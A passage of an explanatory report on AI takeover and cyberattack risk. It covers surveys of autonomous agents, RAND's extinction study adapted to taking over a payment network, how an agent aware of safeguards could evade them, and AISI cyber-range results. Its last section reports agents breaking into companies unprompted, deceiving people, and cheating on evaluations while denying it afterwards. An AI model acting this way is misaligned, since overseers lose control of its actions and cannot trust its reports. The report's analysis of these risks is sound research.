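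Much of the gap comes from differences between the surveys' questions. The survey of managers covered chatbots and forecasting software as well as agents, and it combined two levels of independence in one figure. A chatbot that answers customers' questions without review would count toward that figure, even though it doesn't make decisions across a company. Neither survey shows how many agents can move large sums or change a production line on their own.

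Gravitee's *2.4 million AI agents operating at major firms with no human oversight* (2026) claims that a third of the AI agents at large US and British firms work with no person involved. Gravitee sells tools for controlling agents, so it has a commercial interest in that number being alarming.

Executives surveyed by MIT and the Boston Consulting Group predicted that the number of AI systems with authority to make decisions would rise by 250 per cent within three years, according to StartupCafe's *Agentic AI, noul coleg de muncă*. That would be three and a half times as many, although the forecast comes from people who may be enthusiastic about the technology.

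### Whether firms would take access back

Firms can also restrict agents that fail. A carmaker whose agent orders the wrong parts will soon notice that production has stopped, and will have good reason to give the work back to its clerks. Many companies are cautious even before anything goes wrong. Help Net Security's *Companies want autonomous IT operations but hesitate to let AI act alone* (2026) reports that 90 per cent of companies wanted to move towards IT operations run by agents within two years, but 77 per cent said they hesitated to let AI make an operational decision without human approval. The technical specialists who run these systems favoured supervision more than their managers did.

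*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted AI progress. A series of expensive failures could interrupt the adoption of AI, giving firms time to restore checks and governments time to pass laws.

Kulveit and colleagues reply that limits on AI sacrifice some of its value, and that the incentive to bypass the limits grows with the value lost. A country that restricted AI while others did not might also fall behind them economically. Kulveit and colleagues support such limits but expect them to serve mostly as stopgaps.

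There is plenty of evidence that companies are under pressure to use AI. Wprost's *AI-Agent sprawl* reports a poll of 685 chief information officers, conducted for the software company Dataiku, in which 87 per cent said their chief executive had told them that their job depended on results from AI. Thirty-one per cent said an agent had broken company rules and harmed the business or its customers. In Britain, where the pressure for results was especially strong, 53 per cent said this. Dataiku sells tools for managing AI, so it has a commercial interest in these findings, and the difference between countries could have many causes besides pressure.

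These surveys cannot settle the dispute because they do not show what firms did after an agent failed. A firm may well have restricted the agent in one department while expanding its use in others. Competition seems most likely to weaken limits on agents where the harm is delayed or falls on someone else, and least likely where a failure immediately stops the firm's own production.

Restricting agents after failures also depends on noticing the failures. In Salt Security's survey, only 12.5 per cent of respondents said they could consistently trace everything their agents had done, from the first instruction to the outcome. Carlsmith expects more capable misaligned systems to avoid detectable attempts, and a system that did so might produce no failures to notice.

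## The views that attacks would be limited, or that people are the real attackers

Some critics of the takeover scenarios think that a misaligned AI system could disrupt banks, factories or software firms but not turn the disruption into lasting control. Others think that people are the real attackers, and that worrying about AI systems acting alone distracts from them. The two objections are independent. Robert Lee, chief executive of the industrial security company Dragos, worries mainly about human attackers, and he expects their attacks to kill people.

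### RAND's test of the worst case

The most destructive cyberattacks so far have given the attackers very little power. In 2017 NotPetya, a malicious program linked to Russia, spread from Ukraine to several other countries and did about $10 billion of damage, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, but its makers did not get to run any of the companies it hit.

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon of the American think tank RAND, examines whether AI could kill every human being. According to Michael Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely spread. They then tried to refute it by working out how an AI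 system might use nuclear weapons, disease or climate change. They did not estimate the probability of extinction because they doubted that such forecasts help policymakers.

Even if an AI system could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, some people would probably survive the cataclysm. The explosions would not reach everyone, the fallout would not cover all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs.

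Disease came closer to being a plausible cause of extinction. An illness that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually restore the population. Reducing humanity to 8,000 would require killing about 99.9999 per cent. The researchers thought a combination of pathogens could probably approach total lethality, but some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI system would have to reach them too. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) reports that the researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and did not rule it out.

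The climate scenario challenged the researchers' hypothesis most seriously. Ordinary global warming would leave some habitable places, but a few hundred million tonnes of much more powerful greenhouse gases could leave none. They accepted this as a true extinction threat, although they could not say how AI would be instrumental in it.

They concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

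1. The objective of killing everyone.
2. Control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants.
3. The ability to persuade or deceive people into helping it, and to avoid detection.
4. The ability to keep running without people to maintain it.

Vermeer says that none of the scenarios could happen by accident and that each would be immensely hard to carry out. He also thinks someone could plausibly build a system with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. Combining methods would make extinction easier, because a disease would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining population centres.

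The fourth requirement supports the sceptics' case even for much smaller attacks. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs. A system that wrecked chip factories or stopped power companies from paying their staff would threaten its own survival. It would therefore have to leave much of the economy working, including the engineers and police who would try to remove it.

### Why capability is not the same as power

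In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more generally that AI is comparable to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect it to transform society over decades, and they consider the usual concept of "superintelligence" incoherent.

Narayanan and Kapoor (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025) divide intelligence into capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change its environment. An AI system might be able to plan a bank's payments perfectly, but it has no power over them until the bank connects it to the accounts or it breaks in. They expect people and organisations to keep most of the control, and a growing share of human work to consist of supervising AI.

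They also argue that institutional and regulatory limits make adoption lag furthest behind capability in fields where mistakes are dangerous. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, their later restatement, describes a long causal chain between an improvement in AI and its effects on society. At each step, a firm or regulator can notice a fault or restrict the system. A bank might see an agent misbehave in customer service years before it considers giving that agent authority over large payments.

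Narayanan and Kapoor rely on several safeguards, including audits, monitoring and least privilege, which means giving a system only the permissions its task requires. They also discuss circuit breakers, which halt activity that crosses a set limit, and fail-safes, which put equipment into a safe state when something goes wrong. For example, a carmaker could let its parts-ordering agent buy only from approved suppliers, pause it if daily spending doubled, and have staff audit its orders each month.

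If each of those three safeguards missed one harmful order in ten, and their failures were unrelated, one harmful order in a thousand would get past all three. They could protect much less well against a misaligned agent that understood them, because it could choose actions that none of them covered. Safeguards work best together when they fail for different reasons and the agent cannot see or change them all.

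*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, rejects the claim that such control is enough without alignment (making the system's own goals acceptable). It also disputes that advanced AI will spread slowly. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 response, accepts that the effects may be gradual at first but argues that this does not make AI an ordinary technology.

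The surveys of how companies use agents fit Narayanan and Kapoor's account fairly well so far, since few firms report letting agents make decisions across the business without approval. But slow adoption limits only the access that people give to AI. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about attacks therefore depends on the balance between attackers and defenders, and on resilience, which they define as a system's ability to withstand and adapt to harm.

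Kapoor and Narayanan infer from their main precedent, automated flaw-finding, that systems can stay secure even when machines are better than people at finding flaws. Fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what breaks it, have for years found flaws on a scale people cannot match. Anyone can download fuzzers, but they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems.

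The precedent of fuzzing is good evidence that skill at finding flaws can help defenders more than attackers. It is weaker evidence about AI agents, because an agent can also exploit the flaws it finds, which a fuzzer doesn't do. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves expect a difficult transition, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. They recall that early internet worms briefly gave attackers such an advantage that 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites.

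They want governments to pay for better defences in such places and doubt that restricting AI models would be enough. They argue that restriction relies on a single chokepoint, and that open-weight models, which anyone can download, are only months behind the best closed ones. They are writing about misuse, but fixing a flaw would keep out a misaligned AI system as well as a criminal.

### Control without extinction

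Vermeer's team considered only human extinction, so they excluded global catastrophes and societal collapses that anyone would survive. They did not examine whether an AI system would try to kill people, or whether one could ruin an economy or hold power over a living population. An AI system that could not cause extinction in any RAND scenario could still cause the worst financial crisis in history.

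RAND's four requirements look quite different when the aim is lasting control of something smaller, such as a payment network:

| Requirement for extinction | Would lasting control of a payment network require it? |
|---|---|
| The objective of killing everyone | No. Any goal that money or continued access would serve could be enough |
| Control over key physical systems | Mostly not. Control over accounts and software might be enough |
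| The ability to deceive people and avoid detection | Yes, because the network's owners would be there to look for it |
| The ability to run without human maintainers | No. People would still be running power stations and data centres |

Control is easier to reach than extinction because two of the requirements largely disappear, and deception becomes the hardest one left. But the surviving staff could disconnect servers, restore old records or move payments to another system.

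*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone they want to rule. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, roughly one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The Observatory argues that once an AI system had similar control over people, it could cause human extinction later by any method it chose.

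The comparison shows that taking control can require far less killing than causing extinction. It is less useful for explaining how an AI system would take control, because the German army had already invaded the Netherlands and had soldiers to occupy it. An AI system that shut down a payment network would show that it could do harm, but it would still need a way to make people obey while engineers tried to repair the network.

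Like Karnofsky, the Observatory suggests that an AI system could hire people. In its scenario, the system first steals from banks or cryptocurrency exchanges. The Observatory also objects that a very advanced system would not have to limit itself to the three methods RAND chose. One commenter defended RAND's narrow scope and asked for an example of another strategy. The Observatory concedes that its scenario is speculative and that calculations could do little to prove or disprove it.

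Robots might eventually reduce an AI system's dependence on hired people. In a separate paper, RAND warns that a single software update could let a hostile AI act physically through millions of robots, but that existing security practices, properly applied, could reduce the risk. RAND has also studied a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power systems, which is much more relevant to infrastructure than the extinction study.

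According to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, current systems were still far from able to cause humanity to lose control. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what they would have to do much better: plan independently over long periods, hide their actions, evade oversight, gain access to real-world systems and resist shutdown. Breaking into a company would demonstrate only some of these abilities.

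Those who expect takeover answer that past attacks were limited because of who the attackers were. An extortion gang wants payment, so it has little use for controlling a factory. A government's hackers may hold back for fear of retaliation. Both have a limited number of skilled people, whereas Karnofsky calculates that hundreds of millions of AI copies could work at once. Leo Simonovich, an industrial security executive at Siemens Energy, says in POWER's *Minutes to Exploit—Months to Recover* that today's agents are the least capable that future infrastructure will face.

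This reply seriously weakens any forecast based only on past attacks. An attacker with different aims might stay in a firm's network after a gang would have taken the ransom and left, and one running more copies of itself could attack many firms before any of them had finished repairs. But a larger operation would also leave more traces, so extra copies would not necessarily help a system that had to stay hidden.

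### People who attack with AI

In September 2026, Dario Amodei warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the whole internet within six to twelve months. Two months later, many security specialists described the danger differently in a Financial Times analysis. According to Antena 3's *Atacurile cibernetice cu inteligență artificială au început deja*, their main concern is that states and criminal groups already use AI to attack faster and on a larger scale than the world is prepared for.

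Lee told the newspaper that the situation is less serious than people like to imagine but more serious than most realise. He is one of several specialists who think AI leaders' warnings of theoretical catastrophes distract from this danger. He believes defenders could win but will not.

His argument is about operational technology (OT), which used to take rare expertise and months of costly planning to attack. The makers of Stuxnet spent years preparing and built a physical copy of Iran's centrifuge systems for testing. Because attacks were difficult, many operators protected their OT poorly. Hackers can now have a language model read the equipment manuals and study past accidents, so these systems are becoming easier to attack.

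According to Adevărul's account of his analysis, Lee also worries that Russian groups could feed a model what they have learned from years of operations, including the 2015 and 2016 attacks on Ukraine's power grid, and attack on a larger scale. In 2017, hackers linked to Russia targeted the safety systems of a Saudi petrochemical plant and might have caused a major accident if their program had not unexpectedly shut the plant down. Lee agrees with Amodei that people will die, but for different reasons.

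The evidence that AI speeds up attackers is stronger than the evidence that it lets them control machinery. In an intrusion that Dragos investigated at a Mexican water utility, AI made the human attackers much faster, but they tried and failed to reach the utility's operational technology (OT), according to WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems*.

Most criminals may not need AI's more advanced skills. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry virus in 2017, says hackers mainly use AI for phishing, or tricking people into giving away their passwords. Finding an unknown software flaw takes time and money, and a criminal who can get in with a stolen password has little reason to look for one. Hutchins makes an exception for the most capable states, which he suspects of stockpiling such flaws, though outsiders see only the tools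 those states use.

### What the extortion counts show

Charl van der Walt leads security research at Orange Cyberdefense, part of the French telecoms group Orange. His team tracks cyber extortion, a common crime in which hackers steal data to sell it or demand a ransom. It recorded about 1,500 cases in 2020 and 7,100 in 2025, while the number of active groups rose from 33 to 114.

That is about 45 cases per group in 2020 and 62 in 2025, so most of the growth came from an increase in the number of groups. The Financial Times analysis attributes the rise to the spread of digital systems, the professionalisation of cybercrime, and cryptocurrencies, which made ransoms easier to collect. None of these requires AI. The team recorded another 7,500 cases in the first nine months of 2026, a rate of about 10,000 a year.

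Some of the 2026 attackers may have used AI tools, but van der Walt's team found no automated attack led by AI. He concludes that AI exposes existing security problems.

The finding is good evidence that people still run the extortion business. It is much weaker evidence about misaligned AI systems, because the figures include only crimes in which someone tries to sell data or collect a ransom. They would leave out a system that quietly used a company's servers to run copies of itself, or an agent that broke into a company during a test and demanded nothing.

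Some serious harm would be hard to blame on either a deliberate human attack or a misaligned AI system. Ciaran Martin, former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says his reasonable worst case is an accidental attack that gets out of control, like a far more powerful WannaCry or NotPetya with an AI component. He thinks it would probably not be fully automated. Ambulances would have to turn back and shops would be unable to take payments, although nobody had intended harm on that scale.

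Defenders can also cause disruption. AI now finds software flaws so quickly that organisations struggle to repair them, and in autumn 2026 it contributed to outages without attacking anyone. US officials blamed hurried updates for the outages, which cut off Microsoft email in 70 countries and halted American air traffic.

### Whether one danger distracts from the other

Much of the work that protects a factory from criminals would also protect it from a misaligned AI system. Both need a way in, and patched software, separate networks and tested backups would hinder either one. Vermeer similarly argues that responsible practices by AI developers meant to prevent extinction would also reduce smaller and more certain harms.

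Lee's complaint is stronger where human attackers and misaligned AI systems require different remedies. Research into an AI system's goals does little to protect a hospital from a gang using an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. Arrests and sanctions can deter the gang, but they would not deter an AI agent that took a harmful shortcut while doing its job. A government that paid for only one kind of protection would do little about the other danger.

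People who worry about misaligned AI reply that a tool good enough to help criminals shows what an agent could do alone. The Mexican case partly supports them. The attackers chose the victim, but Dragos found that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, recognised on its own that a system connected to the water utility's equipment might be a critical target. As AI does more of the steps in an attack, people do less beyond choosing a victim and collecting the money.

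Those remaining steps matter a great deal for extortion, since a criminal has to turn stolen data into money without being caught. They matter less for an agent that needs only a password or some computing power. The reply also addresses only whether AI systems have the skill to attack. A criminal's AI tool attacks because the criminal told it to, so its success is not evidence that it would attack without instructions.

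Axios says agents acted autonomously and maliciously in recent incidents, but Simonovich sees no sign of malice in agents' recent break-ins during tests. He thinks the attacks were side effects of the agents' attempts to reach other goals.

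## How well AI systems can carry out cyberattacks

By December 2026, the best AI models could take over a well-protected simulated company network without human help. It is still unclear whether they could do the same to a real company whose security staff were watching, because the main public tests had no such staff.

Much of the evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, often before their release. Its researchers tell the models to attack, so the results measure a model's skill, not whether it would attack without instructions.

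### From single puzzles to simulated networks

The simplest tests are "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a model has to find and use a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels of difficulty, and no model could complete one at the expert level before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73 per cent of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

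Puzzles test one skill at a time, whereas a real intrusion can take dozens of steps across many computers, and the attacker has to remember what it has learned, recognise dead ends and decide what to try next. Puzzles also stop being informative once models solve nearly all of them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes a large gap between Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in turning flaws into working attacks, which their near-perfect scores on older tests did not show.

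AISI also uses its puzzles to estimate a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a given reliability. Task length is the time a human expert would need. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months, which would multiply it by about 2.8 in a year. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, which would multiply the horizon by almost 6 in a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they marked the start of a faster trend.

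At the February rate, it would take a little over two years to get from 16 minutes to 12 hours, the length of the longest task in the set. By May 2026, eight months after Sonnet 4.5 came out, Mythos Preview was succeeding on every attempt at all six tasks that take experts eight hours or more.

Six tasks are too few for a precise estimate, and the times experts would need for most of the set were estimated rather than measured. AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. This limit keeps results comparable over the years but makes them understate what recent models can do. The trend up to February does not depend on any one model, since the doubling time stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months whichever model is left out.

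Tests on cyber ranges come closer to a real attack. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model has to find its own way from one computer to the next. Its realism depends on what the builders include, and the early ranges had no defenders.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones, a cyber range built by AISI to test AI models, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from a first survey of the network to complete control. The model being tested starts with access to the network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete the attack.

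In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

A second range, Cooling Tower, is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the IT sections, so its skill with operational technology (OT) went largely untested. The newer version finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had completed it.

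AISI points out that both ranges were easier than many real networks. They had no active defenders and few of the usual defensive tools, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. A model could therefore try every available approach, whereas a real intruder that did so might soon lose its connection. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones.

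The models may also be more capable than these tests showed. Each attempt on The Last Ones was limited to 100 million tokens, and Mythos Preview was still getting further as it approached that limit. An attacker with more money could let it continue past that point.

### What a success rate of 30 per cent implies

A small improvement in reliability at each step can greatly increase the chance of completing a long attack. Suppose that the 32 steps of The Last Ones are equally hard, and that success at one step does not affect the chance of success at the next. The chance of finishing is then the chance of success at each step raised to the power of 32. Increasing a model's reliability per step from about 96.3 per cent to about 98.4 per cent would double its chance of finishing, from 30 per cent to 60 per cent.

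| Range and model | Attempts finished | Implied reliability per step |
|---|---:|---:|
| The Last Ones, Mythos Preview in April | 3 of 10 | 96.3% |
| The Last Ones, newer Mythos Preview | 6 of 10 | 98.4% |
| Cooling Tower, newer Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 84.2% |

The completion rate doubles if the failure rate per step falls only from 3.7 to 1.6 per cent. Steady improvement in models can therefore look like a sudden leap on a long range. Results from only ten attempts also vary by chance. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent could easily finish three times in one set of ten and six times in another.

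The April results show that the steps were not equally hard. If Mythos Preview had had a 96.3 per cent chance of passing each step, and each attempt had ended at the first failure, it would have completed about 18 steps on average, but it averaged 22. It probably got through the early steps fairly reliably and then got stuck at a few difficult ones. A model that learned to pass those difficult steps would finish far more often, even if it were not much better at anything else.

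Steps are also not equivalent across networks. The same version of Mythos Preview had a much lower implied reliability on Cooling Tower, so its record on one network is a poor guide to how it would do on another.

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt independently has a 30 per cent chance of success, ten attempts give about a 97 per cent chance of at least one success. This is the strongest reason to worry about an AI system that succeeds less than half the time, since it can repeat attempts with little effort.

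But the 97 per cent figure holds only if a failed attempt has no consequences. If every failure led the defenders to shut the attacker out for good, the chance of success would stay at 30 per cent however many attempts it had planned. If half of the failures did, ten planned attempts would give about a 46 per cent chance.

The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the model can always break into three companies out of ten and never into the other seven. Attacking one company ten times then has the same 30 per cent chance of success as attacking it once, but attacking ten companies once each would produce three break-ins on average. A misaligned AI system seeking computing power from any source would therefore gain a lot from making many attempts, while one that needed access to a particular bank might gain nothing.

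### Zero Energy, a network with stronger defences

AISI then spent five months building a harder range called Zero Energy. It represents the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research areas. Each computer has automated protection, and administrators use a dedicated workstation. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design.

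AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the builders planted a route to the target in The Last Ones but not in Zero Energy. AISI told the models to gain administrator control of the research area and gave them no hints.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed the UK's hardest cybersecurity test in all 12 of its runs. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would pass, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that the predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, passed in all 11 runs it completed and that an unrelated fault cut the twelfth short. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

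Luck is unlikely to explain results this consistent. A model with a 75 per cent success rate would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3 per cent of the time.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Both models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges.

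The security company Irregular had tested two of the same models on easier tasks. On its simulated network attacks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94 per cent and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, according to *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. On Zero Energy, which is harder, GPT-5.6 Sol scored zero and GPT-6 Astra scored 100 per cent, a much larger difference than the easier tasks had shown.

### What Zero Energy left out

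The most important omission was a security team. Zero Energy's automated protection ran throughout, but no person or AI system investigated what it detected or tried to remove the intruder. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. He also warned against reading the results as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

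Irregular tested the ability to avoid detection, and GPT-6 Astra scored 52 per cent, compared with 51 per cent for its predecessor. If the same holds for newer models, AI systems are getting better at breaking in much faster than at avoiding detection. Irregular also saw no successful attack by GPT-6 Astra on a fully hardened (very strongly protected) target.

A second weakness is that an error in the range's set-up gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended, although they still had no login details. AISI's researchers, quoted by Mathur, describe this as starting from "assumed compromise". The result is therefore good evidence of what a model can do inside a network, but poor evidence that it could get in from the internet.

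The range had other gaps, most of which made it easier:

- AISI had disabled the safeguards that stop public versions of the models from helping with attacks.
- One of the built-in Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked the latest security updates.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, which most real organisations now use.

However, Zero Energy's simulated network may be more secure than many real ones, Infosecurity Magazine reports. A real company has employees whom an attacker can deceive and old equipment that nobody has updated, and Zero Energy had neither. According to Help Net Security, Haigh considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks by themselves.

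AISI also regards its findings as a minimum estimate of what the models can do, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Better tools, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results.

AISI has also tried models on a real system. Over two weeks, its staff used several models to search a test copy of its research platform for configuration errors. AISI found and fixed several problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. Because the models worked alongside the people who ran the platform, the exercise shows that models can find flaws in a defended system, but it does not show that they could exploit those flaws unnoticed.

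AISI ran Zero Energy without internet access. It had tightened its controls after agents in a July 2026 test acted against real people, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

In September 2026 OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level.

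According to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a model can qualify by finding previously unknown flaws in a range of well-protected systems and turning them into working attacks on its own. It can also qualify by devising and carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

The label describes what the model can do. It does not mean that the model has caused critical damage or would attack without instructions, and it does not describe what an ordinary customer can get the public version to do.

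According to *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, an article on the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, the compromise of Zero Energy supports OpenAI's assessment because both Astra models carried out original research to reach a broad goal. Irregular saw no success against fully hardened targets, which fits the assessment less well. Both findings can be right, since "hardened" has no agreed measure and Zero Energy had no security team. But OpenAI both set the threshold and decided that its model had crossed it, so the independent tests deserve more weight than OpenAI's assessment.

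Safeguards on OpenAI's models will only temporarily restrict access to this level of skill. Haigh expects open-weight models to match Astra's cyber capabilities during 2027, because AISI estimates that they trail the best models by four to six months.

### Turning skill into an estimate of harm

A test score does not show how much damage a model would do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, try to bridge that gap for attacks by people who use AI. They model nine kinds of attack and estimate four quantities for each:

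1. How many attackers there are.
2. How many attacks each one attempts in a year.
3. How likely an attack is to succeed.
4. How much damage a successful attack does.

Multiplying the four quantities gives the expected damage per year. The researchers estimate this first for attackers who use little or no AI, then for attackers whose AI has a particular score on two standard cybersecurity tests. If AI raised each quantity by 20 per cent, the expected damage would roughly double.

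For one kind of attack, nine cybersecurity experts made estimates in two rounds, with a discussion in between. Language models acting as experts supplied estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert checked these for implausible values. A computer then repeatedly drew random values from the estimated ranges to produce a range for the total damage.

The AI systems of 2025 raised the expected damage in seven of the nine cases. The estimates rose significantly further for an AI that could reliably do every task in the two tests. No single quantity accounted for most of the increase, and neither beginners nor experts consistently benefited more from AI.

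Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success. But the tests of 2026 mostly measure the chance of success, which experts already found easiest to estimate.

The model's attackers are people with a motive, so applying it to a misaligned AI system would also require replacing the number of attackers with the number of copies of the system that chose to attack.

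### Attacks that people direct

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including financial institutions and chemical manufacturers. A few of the attempts succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people chose the targets and made a handful of important decisions in each attack. Claude sometimes reported finding things that it had not found.

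The remaining 10 to 20 per cent may be disproportionately important. Suppose an attack includes five decisions that a person usually makes, and an AI system would get each one right 80 per cent of the time. It would get all five right only about a third of the time.

In a campaign that began on 25 September 2026, a hacker sent AI agents to break into more than 1,200 websites over several weeks and left them to work alone, according to *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026). The agents got into about 100 companies, including the farm equipment maker Deere and the engine manufacturer Cummins. The hacker still set the task, started the agents and paid about $5,000 for the AI.

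That is a success rate of about 8 per cent, far below the rates on AISI's ranges. But the hacker spent only about $4 per target, roughly a fortieth of the median cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy. The hacker got more for the money by having the agents try many companies briefly instead of one persistently. The count of breached companies also doesn't show how far the agents got in each, and access to a manufacturer's website does not by itself give an attacker control of its production line.

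In October another hacker used an AI model to attack OpenCode, a programming platform. OpenCode's founder said the model attacked continuously for 48 hours. The attackers got into the accounts of 1.4 per cent of the platform's users and spent their money, in some cases as much as $1,700.

Attacks of this kind seem to be increasing. The NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Some of the rise may come from victims looking harder for signs of AI. Orange Cyberdefense found that AI had led no automated extortion attack, but the finding covered only the first nine months of the year, a period that ended just as the September campaign was starting.

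In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), the NCSC expects AI to increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency but thinks it unlikely to change their goals fundamentally. That judgement is about human attackers. The September campaign shows that an agent can do nearly everything between choosing targets and getting into some of them, so the human mainly supplies the motive and the money.

### A test that could settle the dispute over skill

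People who expect takeover and people who expect containment could agree in advance on a test. A model would start outside several realistic networks, such as those of a bank, a factory and a software company. Each network would have a capable security team that did not know when the attack would come and could disconnect the intruder. Skilled human attackers would attack the same networks for comparison.

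According to Mathur, the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger barriers between its parts, and models will start some runs outside the network and others inside it. AISI also said in May that it was working on ranges with active defences.

If a model usually broke into networks and kept its access for weeks while good security teams searched for it, that would largely refute the argument that AI systems lack the skill for such attacks. Repeated failure would be harder to interpret, because a model that succeeded against one network in ten would still fail 20 times in a row about 12 per cent of the time. It would probably fail against any particular bank, but agents that tried 1,200 companies at that success rate would get into about 120.

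## Whether AI systems attack without being told to

By late 2026, AI agents had broken into companies that nobody had told them to attack, and at least one had tried to deceive real people in the process. In the cases investigators have examined closely, the agents were trying to finish a task or fake having finished it. None of these cases clearly shows an AI system seeking power for its own sake.

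### Overstepping, deception and power-seeking

Suppose a carmaker tells its ordering agent to find a scarce part. The agent oversteps its task if it uses a supplier's password it came across to look through the supplier's stock records. It deceives people to finish the task if it emails the supplier under a purchasing manager's name. It seeks power for its own sake if it keeps the password after the part has arrived simply because it values having access.

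Records of an agent's actions can show that it overstepped its limits or deceived someone. It is hard to prove that the agent sought power for its own sake, because that is a claim about motive and the power might also help the agent complete its task.

But an agent can be dangerous without that motive. One that collected 50 suppliers' passwords to find a single part would fit Bostrom's argument about gathering resources, even if it later discarded them.

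Every model that AISI tested on its cybersecurity evaluations cheated at least some of the time, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI counted as cheating any out-of-scope or prohibited action that served the task's goal. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6 per cent of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. The models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards.

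Much of this cheating is mild. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI says the vast majority of cases it sees involve finding answers on public websites or in old versions of files. The events of July 2026 were far more serious.

### AISI's cyber test of July 2026

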